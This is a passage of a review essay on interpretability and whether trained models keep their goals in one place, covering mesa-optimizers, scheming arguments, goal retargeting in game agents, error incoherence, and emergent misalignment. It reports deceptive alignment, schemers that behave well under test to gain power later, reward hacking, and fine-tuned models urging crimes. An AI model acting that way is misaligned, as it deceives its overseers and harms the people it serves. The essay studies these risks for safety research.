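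Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for where the network implements it. They ran the network on one input, copied the activations of some neurons into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This is a much stricter test than ablation. Both algorithms they tried on the main example passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements. Four of the 56 they tried on the other network passed.

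These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit, and the first two give all the hidden neurons the same labels. They differ only in the output gate, and the two gates give different results only for a combination of hidden values that never occurs. The neuron in the table has three levels of activation, so part of the conflict comes from reducing them to two. But some of the conflict is real. This neuron detects "not both" in half of the 24 readings and "neither" in the other half, and a researcher who had found only one reading would have had no reason to doubt it.

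It isn't clear how this changes with scale. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network to compute several logic functions at once, the number fell, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. A language model is far larger than any of these networks, which suggests more readings, but it also computes far more functions, which suggests fewer.

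Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind having several good explanations. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make identical predictions. The choice matters more when explanations fit every test so far but give different predictions for an untested input. It also matters to anyone who believes, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, that each network contains a unique true explanation. Méloux and colleagues' results are compatible with that belief, but they show that the usual tests can fail to identify the true explanation.

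### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for the ones that would look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have applied probes, sparse autoencoders and several other methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still obtained plausible explanations. The paper proposes a simple check, which is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

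p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 100 random copies matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

One test used probes to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the probes did much better than chance. They weren't reliably better than probes on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction. For identifying parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

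A random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can still learn which words tend to appear in good reviews. These results therefore mean that a successful probe is poor evidence that BERT computes sentiment, not that BERT's activations lack information about it. The paper found something similar when probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors that enter Pythia-160M, before any layer processes them, explained about 45 per cent of the variation. After passing through random layers, they still explained 38 per cent. The trained model's last layers did reliably better than that, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The same caution applies to claims of convergence, since two networks may look alike partly because both preserve patterns in their inputs.

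The paper calls this check a low bar. It can expose an explanation that would fit anything, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network and fail on random ones, as happens with XOR. The paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, or at least say which alternatives they have ruled out.

### Different circuits, one computation

Conflicting circuits may matter less if they all carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The main task was the kind of copying that induction heads do, with unrelated words between a sequence and its repeat.

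They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control group. For each group they ran an automatic search three times, with new words each time. The search deleted connections whose removal hardly affected the output, and the remaining connections formed the circuit. This gave 75 circuits.

Most of the circuits' apparent specialisation came from the search and had little to do with how common the words were. In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands shared on average only 36.6 per cent of their combined connections, but circuits from repeated searches within one band shared only 38.5 per cent.

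Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found for only one band helped particularly with that band's words. They started with the connections common to all five bands and added those found for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band's words and by 73 points on the others'. They also copied the model's internal state from a run with words from one band into a run with words from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both runs used words from the same band.

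These results mean little unless the method can detect a difference when there is one. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers, differing only in their seeds, on a task with two rules. Depending on the first symbol, the network had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules, and ablations confirmed that six of them used different groups of components for the two rules. In all six, the search found clearly different circuits for the two rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

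The copying results are therefore fairly convincing, but the whole circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words got 92 per cent right on common ones, while those found with common words got only 72 per cent right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the circuits also transferred well, but the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models. The study covers one family of models, two simple tasks and one way of varying the input. It also treats each connection as either in or out of a circuit, so it could miss differences between features carried by the same connection.

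The way researchers test a circuit can also make it look more complete than it is. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. In the copying task, this looser test raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that two circuits with different wiring need not be competing explanations, which answers part of the worry about the 85 perfect circuits. They don't answer the part about algorithms, because they didn't test competing accounts of how copying works. They also didn't test whether another training run would produce the same mechanism, since all the Pythia circuits for a given size came from the same trained model. They conclude that nobody should treat a single circuit as the only explanation of a behaviour.

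### How far a finding reaches

Suppose a researcher reports that a certain circuit does the copying in a language model. The claim that "in this model, these connections are enough to copy words like these" can survive all of the objections above if the researcher kept only those connections and compared them with random circuits of the same size. The claim that "this is the copying circuit" is much harder to defend, because another search would probably find a different one. To make a claim about the algorithm, the researcher needs evidence that plausible rival algorithms fail.

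A researcher needs several runs to extend the finding to the training recipe. The repeated runs of small models suggest that overall accuracy, the information in the activations and the timing of learning are mostly similar across seeds. Answers to individual questions often differ, as did the choice of shortcut in Juneja and colleagues' classifiers. Outsiders can seldom check whether the largest models vary in the same way. Saphra said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that researchers rarely see more than one training run of a large model. Saphra also regards variation between runs as a useful tool. If a structure and a behaviour appear together in some runs and are both missing in others, that is stronger evidence of a connection than one finished model could provide.

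The safest claims about networks in general are negative or coarse. Two clusters of classifiers are enough to refute the claim that the same training recipe always produces the same mechanism. Positive claims, such as that language models tend to develop heads that copy repeated sequences, have support from several sizes and families of transformer, but only as descriptions of what a component does. A developer can't use them to predict which heads will do the copying in the next model, or which shortcuts that model will also learn.

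## Does a trained model keep its goal in one place?

Some of the most serious arguments about AI risk concern a model's goal, which their proponents often treat as a separate part that could change while the rest of the model stayed the same. A simple hand-written chess program works this way. It searches through possible moves, and a separate piece of code scores the resulting positions, so reversing the scores would make the program try to lose. Nobody writes such a part into a neural network, but training might produce one.

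### Learned optimisation

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training might produce a network that is itself an *optimizer*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap is useful because it keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, since its designer did the searching.

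Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that give a low loss. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Developers choose the training objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to work well in training.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some other red objects, the agent that looks for red things would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors. A more capable model might understand the training objective and pursue it only as a means to some other end, which they call deceptive alignment.

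They assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective. They consider this reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence. Their definition also requires less than people sometimes think. The network has to represent an objective, but it doesn't have to be possible to replace that objective without changing the rest of the network, because the search could rely on shortcuts that suit only one goal.

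### The goal slot

Some later arguments do assume that the goal is replaceable. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is a report on whether models will *scheme*, that is, behave well during training as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith observes that some analyses of scheming divide a model into a "goal-achieving engine", which contains its knowledge and reasoning skills, and a *goal slot*. In these analyses, changing the goal in the slot immediately redirects the whole engine toward the new goal.

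Assuming that a model has one slot for its goal makes it easy to argue that scheming is likely. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well now and gain power later, whereas a model that values good behaviour for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. The *counting argument* is that most of the goals that could fill the slot and earn a high reward therefore belong to schemers. A related *simplicity argument* is that a schemer can have a very simple goal, and training favours simplicity.

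Carlsmith doubts that real models will be so tidy. Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, where a model divides neatly into a goal and an engine, with "messy" goal-directedness, where a model's apparent goals emerge from many heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in certain situations. Humans are placed somewhere in between. People can plan a job they have never done, but they also take a cookie without deciding to when they pass the jar. Messy goal-directedness can also be efficient. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons out every trade, although the same rules would fail in another market.

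### Retargeting the search

In 2022 the researcher John Wentworth proposed a safety method called *retargeting the search*, which would replace a trained model's goal. Researchers would find the model's search process and the place where it takes in a goal. They would also find the model's own representation of something they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and write it there. The goal that training had produced would then no longer matter. Wentworth acknowledged that choosing the right target would still be hard, and that the method didn't seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

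The proposal needs a search process that accepts many different goals. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, gives several reasons to expect one:

- People have something like it. Wentworth describes a man whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates.
- Search often works by splitting a problem up. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A search process that solves its own subproblems therefore has to accept new goals.
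- Shortcuts often depend on the surroundings more than on the goal. Someone with little free time does well to check the calendar first, whether the plan is a shopping trip or a holiday.
- One general procedure takes fewer weights than many special ones, and Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions.

Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search, found the points about subproblems and shortcuts persuasive but rejected the one about compactness, arguing that penalising large weights in training favours small weights, which is different from favouring short programs. Vendrov also thought that splitting problems up would favour search only in recurrent networks, which repeatedly feed their own output back in, and not in transformers. The objection about transformers is weaker for language models that write out long chains of reasoning,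 since they can read their earlier steps and build on them.

### Objections to the slot

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the models people should worry about probably wouldn't contain a retargetable search. Suppose a model considers ten plans and picks the best. Most of the skill may be in coming up with ten good plans, and a process that learned to do this for one goal may produce no useful plans for another. Changing how the model scores the plans would then achieve little. Shah also asked why gradient descent would keep a model's shortcuts general if the model only had one goal.

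Another participant in the discussion gave the example of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A programmer could easily change its objective to collecting as many pawns as possible. But its methods for judging who is winning would no longer help it decide which moves to examine, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. So even a program that keeps its goal in one place can lose most of its skill when that goal changes.

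Wentworth replied that only the outermost search needs a new target, and that it could go on setting subgoals for itself. Shah agreed that a trained model could be built this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but still expected real systems to be more specialised, with search playing a smaller part. They also disagreed about retargeting people. Shah didn't expect that someone who could read and edit a human brain could easily retarget an adult's search. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be quite unlike a human.

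Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that keeping a goal in a separate slot is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully flexible system has to learn and keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal, in case it is useful for another goal, and has to give up shortcuts that work for only one goal. Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules.

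Wentworth answered that evolution also shaped organisms end to end, without assembling them from separately trained pieces, and they are very modular. This fairly answers the claim that end-to-end training rules out modules, but it gives little reason to expect a goal slot. An animal can have a distinct heart and lungs while its desires and skills are mixed together. The simulations of evolving circuits described earlier are more relevant, because their circuits became modular when the goal kept changing. A model that learned to follow instructions from millions of people also had to accept new goals, unlike one that learned only to play chess.

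### When an inner objective doesn't govern behaviour

Belrose and Pope also argue that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it in any way worth worrying about. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

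The inner objective is to avoid lawsuits, but the system's behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model proposes. If the model proposes a few ordinary plans, the system picks the one that looks safest. If it proposes an enormous number, the system will find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope argue that even then the system wouldn't choose to blackmail the hospital's administrator, because the classifier learned from past medical plans and there is no reason to expect it to give blackmail an extreme score.

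This is a good argument against concluding that a system will pursue a goal with determination just because someone has labelled one of its parts an objective. The imaginary system even has a slot for an objective, since it would pick plans that looked cheap if the hospital replaced the classifier with one that estimated costs. So a slot isn't enough to make a system pursue a goal in flexible or creative ways.

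The example is less reassuring about more capable systems, because this classifier only recognises features of a plan's text. A system that scored each plan by its predicted results could rate blackmail highly if it predicted that blackmail would prevent lawsuits. Belrose and Pope respond that any inner optimizer ultimately uses scores from an internal classifier to select among computations. Even if so, the danger depends on what the classifier can take into account.

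### Are goals anything more than patterns of behaviour?

These objections stem from a dispute about what goals are. Belrose and Pope use *goal realism* for the view that a goal is a basic fact about a system that explains its behaviour. They favour *goal reductionism*, the view that talk about goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On their account, a network learns many heuristics that become active in different situations, and people may find it convenient to say that it has a goal. They say that Dennett and other philosophers hold a similar view.

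The dispute matters for the counting argument, which treats training as if it drew one goal from a large pool. Belrose and Pope show that counting can give badly wrong predictions, using a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Of all the functions that fit those examples, only a tiny share get even half of the other sums right. Counting functions would therefore predict that the network fails on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting goals is no more reliable, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

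Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about what training favours would have been right to take seriously the possibility of failure on new sums. The success of trained networks shows that training favours some solutions over others, but a further argument is needed to show that training disfavours schemers. This seems right. The addition example shows that the counting argument is weak evidence, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent.

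Carlsmith also defended a modest realism about goals. A person may buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, with both the goal and how the ticket will achieve it in mind. Wentworth pointed out that a reductionist could reduce goals to internal mechanisms instead of behaviour. Neither reply requires the goal to be stored in one place, since the traveller's wish to go to New York may be bound up with many habits and beliefs.

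In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Researchers can still test whether changing part of a network changes what the network achieves in new situations, without agreeing on whether that part is "really" a goal.

### Which arguments need a slot?

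If models turn out to have no goal slot, some arguments about risk lose much of their force and others are barely affected.

| Argument | Without a goal slot |
|---|---|
| Researchers can make a model safe by writing in a new goal | Fails in its simple form, because there is no single place to write it |
| Most goals that could fill the slot, or the simplest ones, lead to scheming | Much weaker |
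| Small changes to a model's goal can turn it into a schemer | Weaker |
| Once the goal earns the highest reward, further training improves only the engine | Weaker |
| A schemer will do every training task as well as a sincere model | Uncertain |
| A model may learn the wrong goal and pursue it skilfully in new situations | Stands |
| A mixture of drives may later settle into a long-term goal | Stands |

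The argument about small changes works only if each change raises the reward straight away, because gradient descent can't take later improvements into account. Carlsmith compares the process to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his synapses. A small edit might be enough if the man kept his goals in one place, but otherwise his habits, tastes and patterns of attention would all have to change. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that small changes could do this, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable; people once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve.

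The *crystallization hypothesis* is the claim that training eventually stops changing the goal. Carlsmith writes in *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another section of the report, that the hypothesis makes the most sense if the goal and the engine are quite separable. If they are mixed, improving the engine may keep changing the goal too.

Mixing also makes it uncertain whether a schemer could do every task well. Carlsmith imagines two people with similar general abilities who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and loves the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion will distract him and make him gentler with the animals. Training that rewards good work would then favour Fred. This is only a tendency, because spies and other people sometimes perform well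 in jobs they despise.

The arguments that still hold require far less structure in the model. An agent that has learned to approach red things will go to the wrong place in the new maze whether it searches with an explicit objective or follows a set of reflexes. Carlsmith also describes a model that starts as a mess of heuristics and competing desires and becomes more coherent when it reflects on what it "really wants". In another version, one drive among many starts to motivate some scheming, and training strengthens that drive because it raises the reward. Neither version needs a goal slot at the start. Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that their essay had left out arguments of this kind, which follow the course of training instead of counting its possible results.

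Scheming is still less likely in messy models than in clean ones. A schemer has to behave well because it has calculated that this will bring it power, and it has to stop when the calculation changes. Good behaviour that comes from ingrained habits is harder to switch off. Carlsmith therefore suspects that scheming requires somewhat cleaner goal-directedness than most training tasks do. But messy minds can still be dangerous, as humans show.

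### An agent that looks for cheese

Researchers have examined this question more directly in small game-playing agents. The agents' developers trained them by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to reach cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within a few squares of the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, much like the imaginary agent that learned to look for red things.

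Mini and colleagues could partly predict whether the network would go to the cheese. Predictions based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the square where the two routes split, were right in 82.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps along the path. An ideal planner would use only the number of steps, so this looks more like a reaction to nearby cheese.

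The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works like a small map of the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues picked one of these 11 channels and raised a single activation in it, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the activation's position in the grid.

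This retargeting gave only partial control. The agent was harder to send to places far from the route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better than either. So the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that Mini and colleagues hadn't found. They describe its goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable.

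The researchers may also have changed something closer to a belief than to a goal. If someone moves a petrol station on a driver's map, the driver will go to the wrong street but will still want petrol. The edited agent may still have been looking for cheese, but with the wrong location for it. To replace the goal, the researchers would have had to make the agent look for something else. They did find a direction in the activations that, when added, made the agent more likely to go to the corner. If that direction held the goal of going there, subtracting it should have made the agent less likely to go, but it didn't.

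### A learned planner in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied a kind of recurrent network that plays Sokoban well even though its developers didn't build in any planning procedure.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board, so the network had computed something that wasn't obvious from the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

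Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They built levels where a box could take a short or a long route, and added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent choose the long route. This worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random directions.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. But they found nothing in the network that represented how good a plan was, and at first concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't choose between plans by their value.

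A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the procedure from the weights (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The network has separate channels for each direction, and a high activation in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some weights extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere. If there are two routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers wiped the memory of the 59 channels that held plans, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. They found the same mechanisms in four more training runs, which is good evidence that the result is repeatable.

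Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a real mesa-optimizer. It seems to search, since it builds competing routes, discards bad ones and picks one. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so it should prefer short routes. It usually takes them, but the activations that determine which route it takes don't reflect the routes' length. The network tends to choose short routes because it extends every route at a limited speed, so a short one connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

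The preference for short routes comes from how the search works and isn't stored as a value that someone could change. The aim of reaching the targets also seems to be built into the procedure, in the weights that start routes at target squares. The network is therefore a counterexample to two opposite views, that networks learn only reflexes and that a planner needs a separate slot for its goal.

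### Changing what a Craftax agent pursues

Sokoban has only one kind of goal, so it is a poor test of retargeting. The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt in Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained on a billion steps of play.

The first attempt looked for goals in the activations. Probes could predict which goal the agent seemed to be pursuing, but no better than probes given only the raw input. Steering the agent along the probes' directions didn't make it pursue other goals either. The agent's surroundings and possessions often make it clear what to do next, so the raw input was already a very good guide and probes on the activations had little room to do better. The test would also probably have missed a goal represented in a more complicated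 form.

In the second attempt, the researchers changed the weights. They trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as points only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy at the new task.

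The blog post suggests that the agent has sets of reflexes for particular goals, and that the extra training made some of them stronger. These weights seemed to be tied to specific goals, with no common set that could direct the agent to any chosen goal. The edit also may not show where the agent keeps its goal, because the penalty on changes encouraged small edits, and the earlier experiments on editing facts showed that a successful edit doesn't necessarily reveal where a network stored something. The result still matters for safety because a small change to a model's weights can greatly change what it pursues, even if the model doesn't keep its goal in one place.

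### Goals in language-model agents

Agents built on language models receive most of their tasks as text. A user can replace "fix this bug" with "write a test", and the same model will apply the same skills. The prompt is much closer to a goal slot than anything in the Craftax agent, although it is outside the weights. Swapping tasks this way also supports Wentworth's view that systems with general skills have to accept many goals.

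*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies multi-step programming tasks, such as writing a sorting program that has to merge two halves of a list. It finds attention heads that represent the upcoming step separately from the code that will implement it. The researchers could use the output of these heads to make a model carry out the same step in a different programming language, and they could also turn that output into a description in ordinary words. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the same representation led to the right action in a different language.

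*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies an agent that navigates a grid. Probes of the model's activations recovered a map showing the positions of the agent and its goal, along with plans for several moves. Before the model reasoned in words, its activations contained more of the map and longer plans. Afterwards, the information in them related more to the next move. The information about a goal can therefore change during a single task, so a researcher who looked at only one moment could be misled.

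In both papers, the goal comes from the prompt or is a step towards one that does. The goals in arguments about scheming, by contrast, would have to persist from one task to the next and could conflict with the prompt. Training as well as the prompt affects what a model will pursue, as refusals of harmful requests show. Heads that carry the next step of a program might play no part in that influence of training, so a researcher who found nothing suspicious in them would have little reason to conclude that the model had no hidden goal.

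## Do AI failures look like one wrong goal or many loose parts?

Researchers who can't find a goal inside a model can still study how the model fails. A model with one wrong goal should tend to fail in the same direction, while a model made of many loosely connected habits seems more likely to make mistakes that vary and serve no purpose.

But behaviour is weak evidence about structure, because either kind of system can fail consistently or erratically. The calculator with the cut carry wire makes the same mistake whenever a sum needs that carry. If the wire is loose, the calculator is wrong only some of the time, although it still has the same separate parts. The maze-solving agent often headed for the same corner, even though Mini and colleagues described its goals as redundant and distributed.

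### Measuring how consistent the mistakes are

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into a consistent part and a variable part:

error = bias² + variance
incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. The table uses squared error and a question whose right answer is 1.

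| The model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 nine times in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The model that always answers 0 is wrong in the same way every time, so its incoherence is 0. The model that answers at random has an incoherence of 0.5. The model that is usually right has by far the smallest error and the highest incoherence, because incoherence depends on the make-up of the error, not its size.

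When an answer can only be right or wrong, the measure has a simple meaning. If a model gets a question right in a share p of its attempts, then:

error = 1 − p
variance = p(1 − p)
incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

Over many questions, incoherence is then the chance that a model that has just failed a question would succeed on a second try. Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks in roughly this way, by checking which tests the model's code passed. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula for probabilities.

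Statisticians usually apply this decomposition to models from different training runs. Hägele and colleagues instead applied it to repeated runs of the same trained model, usually at least 30 per question, with different random choices during text generation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included answering science, general-knowledge and safety questions and repairing real software. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

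On all of these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Difficulty could explain this trend, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each science question and coding task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but clearly more incoherent.

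The results on model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, small transformers learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The larger ones had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

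Averaging several attempts reduced variance, as theory predicts, but averaging is rarely possible when actions are irreversible. In a summary of the study, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They therefore recommend relatively more work on badly chosen training objectives and on *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored during training.

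### What the critics objected to

Critics mostly objected to using this measure to make predictions about future AI. One pointed out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. A model that rarely fails can count as very incoherent, even if it pursues a goal with great skill. Another critic noted that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so an excellent player would count as incoherent. The researchers accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. Their revised summary calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent.

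Hägele and colleagues rejected the criticism that their measure ignores scheming models. They replied that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would appear as bias. But it would appear only in situations where the model actually schemed. A model that behaved well whenever it seemed to be under test would make only ordinary mistakes there, and those could be as variable as any other model's. The tasks also left out an important source of consistent failure. Hägele and colleagues write that their training objectives matched what people wanted, and that bias could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing.

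The researchers also argue that systems that steadily optimise one objective are a tiny share of possible systems, so nobody should expect one without considerable effort. This has the same weakness as the counting argument for scheming. Systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny share, yet training produces them. One of the researchers replied that every useful property takes work. That is true, but AI companies are working hard to make models that stay on course through long tasks. The researcher's better reply was that companies try to reduce errors overall, which doesn't determine whether the remaining errors will be consistent.

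Another critic doubted that the main experiment reveals anything about the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support almost any. Short attempts would agree more often no matter who was answering. The researchers could point to the coding tasks, which had no list of options and showed the same pattern, although there may be more ways to write a long repair than a short one. They could also say that the correlation is enough for a forecast, because if long attempts are less consistent for any reason, failures on long tasks will probably vary too.

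Someone else accepted the finding but thought that it lumped together several kinds of failure:

- The model had the relevant information early on, but lost track of it during a long task.
- The model never looked for information that one question would have uncovered.
- The model had the information, took it into account and still chose badly.

Researchers could test each one separately, by repeating the information just before the decision or by giving the model an explicit chance to ask. Failures that persisted after both changes would be cases of bad choice. This critic expected lost information to explain most of the incoherence, but had no measurements to support that.

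The link between long attempts and inconsistent errors is therefore reasonably well supported for models from 2025, but it provides very little evidence about how a much more capable model would behave if it had a goal of its own.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Researchers can learn more about structure by changing one behaviour and seeing what else changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* language models, meaning they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for code, with answers that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

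*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that secure code did not produce it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. So the code itself was not enough, and what it implied about the person or assistant writing it seems to have mattered.

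Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and also found it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. They trained one model on bad advice about car maintenance and asked it for quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be the loss of a safety module added by that training.

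These results count against the idea that a model has separate modules for code, advice and manners, each of which developers can retrain on its own. They don't rule out modules altogether, because damage to one shared part of an organism or a machine can disturb many functions, and a language model might also have a part that all its answers depend on.

### Is a persona a part?

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for a shared cause. They selected the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The strongest, which they named the *toxic persona* feature, normally activated on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model answer like a comically evil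 character, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave much better.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the model's imitation of a bad speaker, because this makes the bad advice more likely. The model then also shows more of that speaker's other behaviour. References to a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some models that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for bad answers.

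Later work supports parts of this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Changing a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small set of directions that existed in the model before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared. Fine-tuning alone made 27.7 per cent of answers broadly misaligned, compared with none when the researchers removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning.

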